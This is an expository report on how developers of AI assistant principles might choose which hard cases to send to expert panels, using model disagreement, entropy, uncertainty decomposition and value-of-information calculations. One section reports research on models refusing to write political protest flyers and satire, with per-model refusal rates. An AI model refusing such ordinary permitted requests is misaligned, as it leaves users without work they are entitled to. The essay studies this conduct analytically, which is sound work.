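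*The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how often models agree on an answer that most people reject. Five people read 150 passages from German newspapers, debates and other sources and decided whether each one used moral values to support a demand. Five models did the same under seven prompts, giving 35 answers per passage. On 12 passages, at least 80% of the model answers were the opposite of the answer chosen by at least 80% of the people. At least 80% of the model answers agreed on about 100 passages, so people reached the opposite consensus on roughly one in eight of those.

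In all 12 conflicts, the models labeled the passage as moralizing and the people did not. More generally, words such as "duty" or "responsibility" often led the models to apply this label to passages that merely reported something. But when two assistants examined the models' departures from the human majority, they classed 10 of these 12 passages as borderline, meaning that either reading was reasonable. In those cases, the agreement within each group had made an ambiguous passage look clear. The one-in-eight rate is at best a rough guide to hard cases, because the task was to recognize a kind of argument, which is easier than deciding how an assistant should behave.

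### Ten models and a protest flyer

The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, examined a possible shared fault in a more political area in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). In March 2026, researchers gave seven kinds of request to ten models from six companies. Two kinds were for political criticism, one as a protest flyer and the other as a satirical limerick. The targets were leaders and institutions in five places that enforce laws against such criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). On average, the models refused 34% of these requests when the target was in a restrictive place and 14% when it was in a permissive one.

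The averages suggest a common pattern, but the results for individual models don't bear that out. The table gives eight of the ten.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
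| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

Two models never refused, and a third refused at nearly the same rate everywhere. A committee of all ten models would split on many of these requests, so a disagreement filter would flag them, but a smaller committee might not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick each refused all five requests for a flyer against the King of Thailand, and Gemini 3 Pro refused four of five. A committee of these three, from three different companies, would almost always agree to refuse, so the filter would discard the case. The filter would flag it if the committee also included Grok 4 Fast or Gemini 3 Flash.

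The refusals are less clearly a fault than the Oversight Board suggests. The Board argues that international human rights law protects political criticism, and that models are extending repressive laws to users in free countries, such as people organizing a protest in Brisbane. But the flyer request was for a protest in Thailand, where the person handing it out could face prosecution. Several refusals mentioned this kind of risk. An expert in human rights and a lawyer who defends protesters might well disagree about what the assistant should do, which makes this a good case for a panel.

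The cause is also uncertain. The Oversight Board couldn't tell whether the pattern came from training data, later training or company policy, and Taiwan, which enforces no such laws, had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. One possible cause is training on text that governments have influenced. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a separate study in which ChatGPT replied that China is not generally considered a democracy when asked in English, but that it depends on the definition when asked in Chinese. If several developers train on the same influenced text, their models could acquire the same slant without anyone intending it.

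### Finding a false consensus

Drawing the committee from different developers helps somewhat, but whether two models share a developer is only a rough guide to whether they make the same errors. Mixing developers made little difference on Helm, and the three language models that repeated Jev's errors came from three vendors. Conversely, Google's two Gemini models behaved quite differently on the flyers. A better approach is to test candidate models on cases with settled verdicts and keep those whose mistakes overlap least.

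A model that errs differently from the others is useful only if it is right where they are wrong. The Slovene-centered GaMS models were more accepting of the truck seller's claim, but they matched the human majority on only about 80% of all scenarios. When Rao and Callison-Burch passed a decision model's uncertain verdicts to a language model, accuracy was at most 2.7 points higher than the best single judge's, even with the cutoff for "uncertain" chosen in hindsight.

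Adversarial rewriting doesn't require models to disagree, and it can reveal inconsistency in a single model. Someone changes one fact in a case and checks whether the answer correctly changes or stays the same. The flyer requests worked this way, varying only the place and the target. In one refusal, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it would not make protest materials against any political figure "regardless of country", yet it made all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against Charles III. For the father who copied his daughter's messages, a rewrite might say that she gave him the passcode and agreed to checks. If every model still declines because he read them in secret, they are probably reacting to the general situation instead of the facts.

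This method is limited because somebody has to guess which fact matters. The Oversight Board suspected that national speech laws mattered and built its test around them. A model asked to write the variations may overlook the same facts as the models it is testing. Translating the case is worth the small effort, given the two answers about Chinese democracy, though a different answer in another language could also come from a poor translation.

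Comparing models' answers with human judgments can reveal faults that nobody suspected. A developer could sample cases on which the models agree unanimously, collect a few crowd ratings for each, and send experts the cases on which most raters disagree with the models. If one case in eight showed such a conflict, as in the German passages, 400 cases with five ratings each (2,000 ratings in total) would yield about 50 for experts to review. The result would depend on who the raters were. In the study by Becker and colleagues, student assistants marked 23% to 24% of passages as moralizing, while more experienced annotators marked 38% on average.

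People can also share the models' mistakes, since models learn from what people write. Spiro compared the errors human forecasters made before ChatGPT's release with the models' errors in the same five subject areas, and found a correlation of 0.87. Five data points are weak evidence, but they are a reason to doubt that a case is settled when models and crowd raters agree.

The remaining remedy is to run a compliance check on low-disagreement cases to find unanimous answers that contradict the text, such as the refusals to write the vaccine essay in the stress test. These answers are rare, but at the stress test's rate of 0.7% for the least divisive scenarios, 100,000 of those scenarios would contain about 700.

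But the checker is usually another model, and it may share the error it is supposed to catch. Kim and colleagues found that judge models overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. Asking the checker to write down what the text requires before it sees any answers might reduce this effect, though it can't correct a misreading that all the models share. A compliance check also can't find cases where every model follows the text but the text itself is wrong. If crowd raters accept the answer too, only a specialist is likely to object, and a specialist will probably see such a case only through a random audit, which a later section covers.

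## Separating unclear principles, uninformed models and divided experts

Suppose a model predicts that experts would split evenly on whether the assistant should interpret the daughter's messages for her father. One possible reason is that the privacy commitment is worded so loosely that careful readers apply it in opposite ways. Another is that the model lacks the information to predict how experts would rule, even though nearly all would rule the same way. Or the experts may really disagree.

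Each explanation needs a different response. If the principle is loosely worded, it should be redrafted. If the model is uninformed, there is good reason to get an expert verdict. If the experts are divided, extra verdicts only measure the division more precisely, so it makes sense to hear the case once and then decide how the rule should treat the division. The rule could take one side, allow both answers, or tell the assistant to ask the father what he is afraid of before it reads anything.

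### How many readings a rule allows

In American law, agencies turn vague statutes into precise regulations, and judges follow accepted methods of reading them. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tries a version of both on AI principles. The researchers took 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published in 2023 and rephrased them as commands, such as "Your response must minimize long-term risks for humanity." Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then judged whether answers in real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection, complied with each rule. The researchers tested all the rules on 1,000 conversations, then tested the five that most divided the models on 5,000.

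They measured disagreement as the entropy of the pooled judgments. If p is the share of interpreters who say that an answer complies, entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The entropy is 0 bits when all the interpreters agree and 1 bit when they split evenly between two answers. With five interpreters, one dissenter gives 0.72 bits and a 3–2 split gives 0.97.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented on more than half of the conversations. The panel split on 86% of conversations over a rule that answers must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and on 94% over a rule about recognizing a right to universal equality. Much of this disagreement is probably about whether the rules apply. A literal reader can say that a soup recipe fails to recognize equal rights because it never mentions them, while a more relaxed reader can say that the rule doesn't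 apply to recipes. He and colleagues point out that Anthropic's training method doesn't explicitly check whether a rule applies to a situation. Rule writers could probably remove a good deal of this disagreement by stating when each rule applies.

The team first tried telling the models how to interpret the rules, without changing the rules themselves. It used twelve strategies adapted from *Reading Law*, a guide to legal interpretation by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner, such as keeping to the ordinary meaning of the words, following the rule's purpose, or not extending a rule to situations it doesn't address. For each of the five rules, the best strategy cut average entropy by a quarter to a third, for example from 0.81 to 0.55 for the equality rule. But the best strategy differed from rule to rule. Reading for purpose lowered entropy from 0.59 to 0.40 on a rule against making assumptions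 about the user, but made no difference on a rule about preferring human control. Choosing the best of twelve strategies after seeing the results also overstates the improvement.

The other remedy was to rewrite the rules. For this, a single Qwen model served as twelve interpreters by applying each of the twelve strategies. The team trained a smaller model to propose new wording, rewarding it when the interpreters agreed and when the text stayed close to the original. The table shows the best revisions of five rules, tested on the 5,000 conversations.

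| Subject of the rule | Average entropy before | Average entropy after |
|---|---|---|
| Torture and cruelty | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, reputation and family | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These are large reductions, but they don't all come from greater clarity. The original torture rule required the model to "discourage and oppose" cruelty, while the revision requires it not to promote or condone cruelty, so the soup recipe now passes under any reading. Most of the seven people who reviewed the change thought it preserved the meaning, but the model no longer has to speak against cruelty, and a developer might have wanted that stronger requirement.

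A simpler method, which prompted a model for rewrites without training it, turned the rule on long-term risks into a demand for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Most reviewers found the meaning preserved in only one of that method's five rewrites. Entropy is therefore a poor target by itself, since a rule that nothing could violate would have zero entropy.

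The averages also come mostly from ordinary conversations. The revised privacy rule says that an answer must not infringe upon anyone's privacy, which is easy to apply to most requests. But it makes it no clearer whether explaining a daughter's copied messages to her father infringes upon her privacy. Writers who want to know whether a redraft has helped with hard cases should measure entropy on those cases as well.

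A more basic objection is that some rules should stay open to interpretation. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that He and colleagues treat disagreement over "humanity's benefit" as noise when it reflects several defensible moral positions. They add that agreement among all the models might have been more troubling, because a contested choice would then look like the only correct reading. This is persuasive for broad moral terms but much less so for the soup recipe, where nobody's moral position is at stake. He and colleagues accept that ambiguity can be a legitimate trade-off and that their method doesn't guarantee the meaning the rule's author intended.

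Gur-Arieh and colleagues also distinguish ambiguity, where a term has several separate meanings, from vagueness, where it has one meaning with an unclear boundary. The privacy commitment is ambiguous about whether it covers the daughter as well as her father. The writers have to choose one meaning, and they can do so without a panel if they know what they meant. A rule that allowed a parent to see messages showing "serious danger" would be vague, and a few expert verdicts on cases near the boundary would help the writers more than another synonym for "serious".

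The two sets of interpreters also disagreed about different rules. The equality rule caused the most disagreement among the five models, but it was the most stable of all 56 rules when one model applied the twelve strategies. The torture rule divided the five models on only 24% of conversations, but it had the third-highest entropy across strategies. When models disagree about a rule but changing the reading strategy makes little difference, the cause may be how strict each model is by default, just as the evaluators in the stress test differed in how often they objected. Variation across strategies within one model is better evidence that a rule's wording is open to interpretation.

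### Undecided readers and opposed readers

Entropy also can't distinguish shared uncertainty from disagreement. Two interpreters might each think it equally likely that the privacy commitment permits or forbids reading the messages. Alternatively, one might be certain that it permits this and the other certain that it doesn't. In both cases the pooled judgment is 50/50, so its entropy is 1 bit. Yet the undecided pair may need more facts or a clearer rule, while the opposed pair have each found a definite meaning.

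Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, use a score that separates the two. They ask each reader whether a policy permits a case and, separately, whether it prohibits the case. A reader who answers "yes" and then "no" gets a value x of 1, the reverse gets 0, and two identical answers get 0.5. The score for a case is then

4 × average of x(1 − x) + 4 × variance of x

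The first term measures how undecided individual readers are, and the second measures how much they differ from one another. The undecided pair score 1 + 0, and the opposed pair score 0 + 1. Dong and colleagues mostly used simulated readers. They compared these with real people in only one domain, university speech policies, where the two sets of scores correlated substantially.

Separating individual uncertainty from disagreement between people is useful because they respond to different treatments. Dong and colleagues describe Judgment Sieve, an earlier workflow by Chen and Zhang that added context where individuals were unsure and arranged deliberation where they disagreed with each other. Matching the treatment to the problem reduced both, whereas giving every item the same treatment tended to reduce one and worsen the other.

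Missing facts can also make experts look more divided than they are. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, examined how often physicians disagreed about whether a chatbot's answer to a medical question met a given standard. They disagreed on 13.2% of cases when the question involved no uncertainty, and on 13.4% when medicine had no settled answer. When the question was missing context or had ambiguous phrasing, they disagreed on 28.0%. These categories explain only about 3% of the variation, and most cases had just two graders, so the study can't be used to predict which cases will divide physicians. Still, the higher rate is a good reason to fill in missing facts before paying a panel. For instance, the father hasn't said whether he has custody of his daughter, and two experts who assume different answers may appear to disagree about privacy.

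People who prepare training data already tend to fix the instructions before they draw conclusions about the annotators. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), annotators first worked through about 50 pilot samples to find gaps in the guidelines. The researchers fixed those gaps before they collected five independent labels per sample and treated the remaining disagreement as real. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) shows how an unclear policy can make an annotator look mistaken. One annotator marked answers as unsafe when they merely deflected a request. This looked like an error when compared with the official labels, but the policy had never said whether deflection was enough to make an answer safe.

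### What the model doesn't know

Suppose that the facts are complete and the wording is clear, and a model still predicts a 50/50 split. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, offers a way to tell whether the model is ignorant or the experts are divided. He divides the uncertainty about the next expert's verdict into two parts:

total uncertainty = irreducible uncertainty + reducible uncertainty

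Further verdicts would remove ignorance about how the judges are split (reducible, or epistemic, uncertainty), but they would only measure the division itself (irreducible, or aleatoric, uncertainty). Total uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted split. The irreducible part is the average entropy of the splits that are still plausible, and the reducible part is how much one more verdict is expected to reveal about the true split.

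Lail calculates them by counting evidence in units of one verdict. A small statistical model learns from past verdicts how many units to assign to the AI's prediction, and each real verdict on the case adds one more. If a 50/50 prediction has n units of evidence, the standard deviation of the true share is √(0.25 / (n + 1)).

Two cases can have the same predicted split of 50/50 but different amounts of evidence behind it, say 5 units and 50. With 5 units, the standard deviation is about 0.20, so the true split could easily be 70/30 in either direction. With 50, it is about 0.07, so the true split is probably close to even. Total uncertainty is 1 bit for both, so ranking by entropy gives them the same priority, even though the reducible part is about 0.13 bits with 5 units and only 0.014 with 50. One more verdict in favor of reading the messages would move the estimate from 50% to 58% in the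 first case and to 51% in the second.

Lail first tested the method on 500 synthetic three-sided dice. Each die's true odds represented the true split among experts, and each roll represented one verdict. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra predicted how 100 rolls of each die would fall, based on a description of the die. The descriptions ranged from no information to strong hints. The method then used the results of zero to ten rolls.

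The method separated the two parts well. The reducible estimate correlated at 0.66 with the actual error and 0.08 with the die's true randomness, while the irreducible estimate correlated at −0.12 and 0.45. With more rolls, the reducible part fell from 0.190 to 0.052 and the irreducible part barely changed. However, Lail gave the method a label that a developer with a pool of hard cases doesn't have, the level of detail in each description, which showed in advance which predictions rested on good information.

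### Asking a model how sure it is

The dice experiment is strong evidence against relying on a model's stated confidence to choose cases for experts, although sending them the low-confidence cases would be much simpler. The error in the table is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true odds, from 0 (exact) to 2.

| Description of the die | Average error | Average stated confidence (0–100) |
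|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| Weak hint | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Hint at the direction of the bias | 0.34 or 0.41 | 59.1 |
| Strong hint | 0.007 | 14.8 |

(Lail gives both figures for the third row, in different tables.) The model's confidence was highest when it had no relevant information, and fairly low when its predictions were almost exactly right. Sending the least confident predictions for more labels did no better than choosing at random.

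The model may have understood the question differently and been confident only that equal odds are the best prediction when it has no information. This would make the numbers less absurd, but no more useful for triage. On the human judgments described next, its stated confidence averaged 90.3 although its predictions were poor. Lail tested one model with one prompt design, so other models may do better. Anyone who wants to use stated confidence, or the "hard to say" option that some models handled sensibly on legal opinions, should first check it against cases with known verdicts.

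### Fewest labels first

The second experiment used ChaosNLI, a collection of 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. GPT-5.6 Terra predicted how those people would split, and its average error was 0.458, about three times the 0.158 that chance variation among annotators would produce. Lail revealed up to ten labels per pair, then used each of several ranking rules to select a tenth of the pairs for further labels. He scored the rules by how much error those labels removed.

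Ranking by reducible uncertainty removed 15.0 units of error, while ranking by entropy removed 8.2, no better than the 8.3 from random choice. But simply choosing the pairs with the fewest labels first removed 14.3, and its difference from 15.0 is well within the margin of error. This simple rule did about as well because the model's prediction was worth around five labels for every pair. The pairs therefore differed mainly in how many real labels they had, which can be counted without the model.

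The comparison with entropy is also weaker than it looks. Before the experiment, Lail planned to test a slightly different version of his score, which removed 12.7 units, and its advantage over entropy could have been due to chance. The 15.0 comes from one of seven rules he compared, and he describes that result as exploratory. The gains are also small, as 15.0 units over 311 pairs is about 0.05 per pair.

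### From predicting labels to writing rules

Unlike ChaosNLI, a new pool of hard cases has no expert rulings, so "fewest labels first" can't rank cases that all have zero labels. Lail also finds that ranking by reducible uncertainty nearly agrees with ranking by entropy when every case has the same amount of evidence. His method could then improve on entropy only if the model's predictions are more trustworthy on some cases than on others, which ChaosNLI couldn't test.

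A developer could still use the general idea by counting verdicts on similar cases. A developer with 200 verdicts on medical advice and none on parents who read their children's messages should probably send the father's request to the panel before another question about dosage. Lail's statistical model can account for this because it includes how close a case is to those already labeled. But he knows of no public dataset for testing whether the model works better than counting.

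Lail's aim also differs from that of other systems for deciding when to consult a person. He wants to predict labels, so if a model correctly predicts that experts split 50/50, he counts its error as zero. He therefore advises sending experts the items the model lacks information about, and skipping those on which people genuinely disagree. The other systems, including some with statistical guarantees covered in a later section, are designed to find a single correct verdict, which a divided panel can't supply.

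Divided cases may be among the most important for rule writers to know about. A rule has to guide the assistant even when experts disagree, and a predicted percentage doesn't show why they disagree or which facts would change their minds. Lail's advice is sound for a tenth verdict on a case already known to be divisive, but it doesn't justify skipping the first expert review, particularly if the only evidence of division is a model's prediction.

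"Irreducible" here means only that more verdicts of the same kind can't remove the uncertainty. The experts might still agree after a redraft, an extra fact or a discussion. He et al., for example, describe the entropy among their interpreters as an approximation of irreducible uncertainty, and then reduce it by changing the text.

One hearing gives only a rough measure of how divided experts are. If experts as a whole are split 50/50 and four of them vote independently, they will be unanimous one time in eight. If experts are split 90/10, a panel of four will still have at least one dissenter about a third of the time. The panel should therefore vote both before and after it deliberates, so that the first votes are independent. The writers should also give more weight to the panel's reasons than to the vote count. If the size of the split matters, a short questionnaire to thirty more experts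 would measure it better than a second hearing.

It also helps to ask the panel separately what the text requires and what the assistant should do. If the experts agree that the assistant should decline the father's request but disagree about whether the privacy commitment covers the daughter, the writers need to clarify the text and can use the agreed verdict as a guide. If the experts agree about the text but disagree about the right answer, better wording won't settle the disagreement, but their reasons may narrow it. Suppose a psychologist would help the father of a fourteen-year-old and a family lawyer would not, but both would help if the girl were nine and decline if she were seventeen. The writers can then settle the rule for those two ages and concentrate on the years in between.

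## Estimating what a verdict would change

A hearing is a waste of money if the writers of principles would keep the same wording whatever the panel decided, even if they learn a lot from it. Ranking cases by the value of their verdicts therefore has to start with the decision each verdict could change.

Decision theorists call this worth the value of information. Raiffa and Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, a book first published in 1961, treated it together with opportunity loss, the amount by which a choice falls short of the best one available. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), a paper on designing experiments with AI, credits the idea to Howard in 1966 and restates his definition as the improvement a decision-maker can expect from seeing a result before choosing. Put in terms of losses, this becomes

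value of information = expected loss under the best decision now − expected loss under the best decision after the verdict

Before the hearing's cost is subtracted, the value of a verdict can't be negative, because someone who learns nothing useful from it can still make the choice they would have made anyway.

### One rule and one panel

Suppose the writers have drafted a rule for requests like the father's: when a parent pastes in a child's private messages, the assistant reports any signs of danger and explains nothing else. The alternative is to leave the messages alone and help the parent prepare for a conversation. The writers estimate a 0.3 probability that their draft is wrong and the alternative is right. Keeping a wrong rule and replacing a sound one each result in a loss of L.

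Without a verdict, keeping the draft has an expected loss of 0.3L and replacing it has an expected loss of 0.7L, so they should keep it. A perfect verdict would always reveal the right rule and reduce the loss to zero. It is therefore worth 0.3L, and no other evidence on this question could be worth more.

A real panel makes mistakes. If it is right 85% of the time, both when the rule is wrong and when it is sound, the probabilities are as follows.

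| | Rule is wrong | Rule is sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel rejects the rule | 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.255 | 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.105 | 0.360 |
| Panel accepts the rule | 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045 | 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595 | 0.640 |

If the panel rejects the rule, the probability that the rule is wrong rises from 0.3 to 0.255/0.360, or about 0.71. The writers should then replace it, and they lose L only if the panel rejected a sound rule (joint probability 0.105). If the panel accepts the rule, the probability that it is wrong falls to 0.045/0.640, or about 0.07. The writers then keep it and lose L only if the panel accepted a wrong rule (joint probability 0.045). The expected loss is 0.30L without the verdict and 0.105L + 0.045L = 0.15L with it, so the verdict is worth 0.15L, half of what it would be worth if the panel did not have a 15% error rate.

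Now suppose the writers were more confident at the start, with a prior probability of only 0.1 that the rule is wrong, so their expected loss from keeping it is 0.10L. If the panel rejects the rule, the probability that it is wrong rises to 0.085/(0.085 + 0.135), or about 0.39. That is still below one half, so they should keep the rule whether the panel approves or rejects it, and the verdict is worth nothing. If they followed the panel regardless, their expected loss would rise to 0.15L.

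With a prior of 0.5, the writers lose 0.50L whichever rule they choose. After the verdict they follow the panel and lose 0.15L, so the same panel is worth 0.35L. When both mistakes cost the same, all three results come from one formula, where p is the prior:

value = (the smaller of p and 1 − p, minus the panel's error rate) × L, or zero if that is negative

Ranking by uncertainty would give a different answer. *Model Discovery Agent* distinguishes value of information from expected information gain, which Lindley proposed in 1956 and which counts learning whether or not it affects a choice. The previous section's ranking by reducible uncertainty also counts learning this way. At a prior of 0.1, the panel's verdict gives no reason to change the rule, yet it still provides about 0.15 bits of information, nearly half of the 0.33 bits it provides at 0.3.

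Some AI systems already use this distinction to decide what to ask people. *LAVOIR* (2026) describes a model that sends customer conversations to the right team. In one example, it asks about the seller and the problem but skips three other details because no answer about them would change where the conversation goes.

### Similar cases and Callander and Clark's model

A verdict usually affects more than one case. If L is the cost of one wrong answer, the values for all the similar cases can be added up. (If L already covers everything the rule governs, adding them would count the same harm twice.)

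The verdict becomes a less reliable guide as the facts change, which one can treat as a fall in the panel's accuracy. With a prior of 0.3, a verdict is worth 0.15L if it is 85% reliable, 0.05L if it is 75% reliable and nothing if it is 70% reliable. Suppose the father's verdict would be 85% reliable for 40 requests in a pool, 75% reliable for another 100 and 70% reliable for another 1,000. The first 40 contribute 6L, the next 100 contribute 5L and the 1,000 loosely similar requests contribute nothing. The total of 11L is far more than the 0.35L that the panel could add on an isolated case with a prior of 0.5.

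Callander and Clark (2017), in *Precedent and Doctrine in a Complicated World*, ask which case a high court should hear when lower courts will reason from its decision. They arrange cases along a line according to their facts. Each case has a legal outcome, a number that is positive if the court should permit the conduct and negative if it should not. The further the number is from zero, the clearer the case and the more harm a wrong ruling does. The outcomes along the line follow Brownian motion, a random path. Nearby cases tend to have similar outcomes, but the path can cross zero several times. The high court can spend a fixed amount of resources to hear one case and learn its exact outcome. Lower courts see only the facts of new cases and the outcomes of old ones.

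For a case at position x between two decided cases at l and r, with outcomes ψ(l) and ψ(r), the best estimate lies on a straight line between them:

expected outcome = ψ(l) + [(x − l)/(r − l)] × [ψ(r) − ψ(l)]

variance = [(x − l)(r − x)/(r − l)] × σ²

Here σ² measures how erratic the path is. Lower courts therefore reason by analogy from the nearest precedent on each side, giving more weight to the closer one.

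For the father's request, the line could be the child's age. Suppose the panel has decided that the assistant should interpret a nine-year-old's messages (+1) and, more firmly, that it should not interpret a seventeen-year-old's (−3). The expected outcome falls by half a point with each year of age and reaches zero at eleven, so the closest call is at that age. The variance is largest at thirteen, halfway between the two precedents.

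Callander and Clark prove that the best case to hear lies strictly between these two points, unless they coincide. At eleven, the assistant's answer is as likely to be wrong as right, but the true outcome is probably near zero, so a mistake tends to do little harm. At thirteen, the outcome is less certain, but most of the plausible outcomes support the same answer. If σ² is 1 and requests are spread evenly over these ages, the expected gain across all requests is about 1.5 for hearing a case at eleven, 1.6 at twelve, 1.4 at thirteen and 1.0 at fourteen. The daughter's own age is therefore not the most useful one to ask about. The gain at eleven is close to the gain at twelve, though, so choosing the closest call would lose little here.

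When the court has a precedent on only one side of the boundary, such as the verdict at nine, the model implies that it should next pick a child old enough that it expects the opposite answer. Later cases would then have a precedent on both sides. Cases between two precedents that agree also have some value in the model. Most such hearings confirm the expected answer and change nothing, but an unexpected outcome creates an exception with a boundary at each end. Eventually the court stops hearing cases in an area because what it could still learn no longer justifies a hearing.

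This argument is theoretical. Real cases differ in many facts at once, and a panel can get the true outcome wrong. Callander and Clark also assume that all the judges want the same outcomes and that the high court considers only the current period. The result is still useful because it rules out the shortcuts of always sending the closest call or always sending the most unusual case.

How many cases a verdict covers also depends on how the panel words it. *Scope and precedent* (Clark, 2015) models the trade-off between precise rules, which control fewer cases, and less precise ones, which apply more widely but with less certain results. A ruling about other people's private messages covers far more cases than one about fourteen-year-olds whose parents know the passcode, but it leaves more room for misreading.

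### Measuring similarity

Hard cases have no ready-made measure of similarity, so a developer has to estimate it. The usual method, which the stress test used to thin out similar scenarios, is to measure the distance between numerical representations of the texts. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of this method on posts about hostility between men and women from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. The system labels a new post by a vote among the nearest stored cases. It caught 64.6% of the violating posts when it compared the original content, 72.5% when it compared summaries, and 85.2% when it compared structured descriptions. These descriptions recorded the topic, the main claim and the type of expression, and kept the most telling phrases word for word.

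Each stored case also has its own similarity threshold, which the team set by testing on posts with known labels. A case with only implicit hostility needs a closer match before it can vote. If no stored case meets its threshold, the post goes to a human reviewer.

The improvement depended on a model trained on 100,000 annotated posts, which few developers of principles will have. They could instead describe cases by the dimensions that experts name in workshops, such as the child's age, consent and signs of danger, and then test this measure of distance against past verdicts. If pairs of decided cases at a given distance received the same verdict only 70% of the time, a new verdict shouldn't count for much in predicting the verdicts on cases that far from it.

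### Redundant and complementary cases

Two near-identical cases are usually worth less than twice as much as one. Take the rule with a prior of 0.3 again, and suppose the panel hears two cases that test it equally well and that its errors on them are independent. If the panel rejects the rule both times, the writers replace the rule. If the verdicts conflict, they cancel out, and the writers keep it. The expected loss falls to 0.099L, so the pair is worth about 0.20L, compared with 0.15L for one case. If the cases are so alike that the panel would repeat any mistake, the second adds nothing. Lu and colleagues likewise recommend keeping stored cases distinct, because near-copies can multiply a labeling error without covering anything new.

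Two cases can also be worth more together than separately. With a prior of 0.1, one verdict was worth nothing. But if the panel independently rejects the rule in two cases, the probability that the rule is wrong rises to about 0.78, which is high enough to justify replacing it. The pair is worth about 0.05L.

The effect is stronger when two cases differ in a single important fact. Suppose the writers are considering an exception that lets the assistant explain a child's messages if the child has agreed to checks. The exception belongs in the text only if the panel would decline without the child's consent but help with that consent. Suppose each of these has a probability of 0.5, the two are independent, and the verdicts are always accurate. The exception is then right with probability 0.25, so leaving it out has an expected loss of 0.25L.

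If the panel hears only the case without consent, half the time it helps anyway and the exception is unnecessary. The other half of the time it declines, and the exception is equally likely to be right or wrong, so the expected loss is 0.5L either way. The average expected loss is still 0.25L, so hearing this case alone is worth nothing, and the same is true of the case with consent. Hearing both settles the question, so the pair is worth 0.25L. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents ask people for missing facts, accounts for this by valuing each fact both alone and in combination with others.

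A docket built from the top of a ranked list will contain too many near-copies and miss useful pairs. A better method is to choose one case, estimate how its verdict would change the priors of the remaining cases, and rank those cases again. Each pair that differs in one fact should be ranked as a single item.

### The two-draft test

The formulas need a figure for how much depends on a verdict. A developer can estimate it by preparing for each possible verdict in advance:

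1. Write the revision that each verdict would lead to. If the writers would keep the current text after one of them, that text serves as one draft.
2. Have a model decide a stored set of cases under each draft.
3. Count the cases whose outcome changes.

For the father's request, one draft has the assistant report signs of danger, and the other has it leave the messages alone. Suppose the two drafts lead to different outcomes in 330 of 10,000 stored cases. If running the first draft twice changes 150 outcomes by chance, the revision accounts for roughly 180 of the 330. At a prior of 0.3 and a loss of L per wrong outcome, the verdict would be worth about 180 × 0.15L = 27L. At a prior of 0.1, it would still be worth nothing, however many outcomes changed.

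If the two drafts are the same, the panel isn't needed, and the writers have found this out with only some drafting. The full test takes more work. With a shortlist of 200 cases and 2,000 stored cases, writing two drafts per shortlisted case means collecting 800,000 answers, and a repeat run to measure chance variation brings the total to 1.2 million.

Pinterest already does something close to this in content moderation. Its experts relabel a stored set of posts under a new policy, and the company maps which labels change before it adjusts any human or AI moderators (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026, *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*). But this relabeling would use up the expert hours that triage is meant to save. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) notes that relabeling old data after a policy revision is often impractical, and describes putting the policy text into a model's prompt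 instead. A model can then apply two draft policies before either is adopted.

The model will make mistakes when it applies the drafts. On Pinterest's adult-content set, seven of the eight model and prompt combinations were less accurate than a single non-expert reviewer, and the best, GPT-5 with one of its two prompts, was only 0.9 percentage points more accurate. Newer models may do better. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for moderating images under changing policies, reports that even people easily misjudge an example when a small clause changes the correct answer. Two drafts often differ by only a clause like that, so a person should read a sample of the changed outcomes.

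The count also depends on how broadly the drafts are worded. In Lu and colleagues' benchmark, a revision that added exceptions changed the labels of 10,000 of 50,000 posts. They designed the benchmark to study policy changes, so one in five probably isn't typical. Still, a carelessly broad exception in a draft could push an unimportant case to the top of the list.

Active learning, the field that produced query by committee, offers a more automatic substitute. *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes expected gradient length, which selects the example that would change a model most if added to its training data, and expected loss reduction, which selects the one that would leave the fewest expected errors. A developer could train a small model to predict panel verdicts, add a candidate case with each possible verdict in turn, and measure how much the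 predictions for other cases change. Expected loss reduction is the safer method. *Retrieving Quantum Information with Active Learning* (2019) points out that methods like expected gradient length, which look at one example at a time, tend to pick more outliers than methods that consider the whole dataset. A bizarre case may change the model a lot without improving its answers to ordinary requests.

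The disagreement score is an even rougher substitute. According to *Active Learning with Selective Time-Step Acquisition for PDEs* (2025), disagreement within a committee can stand in for expected error reduction only if we assume that a new label mainly removes disagreement at or near the labeled example. A divisive case with thousands of similar cases gets the same score as an equally divisive one with none.

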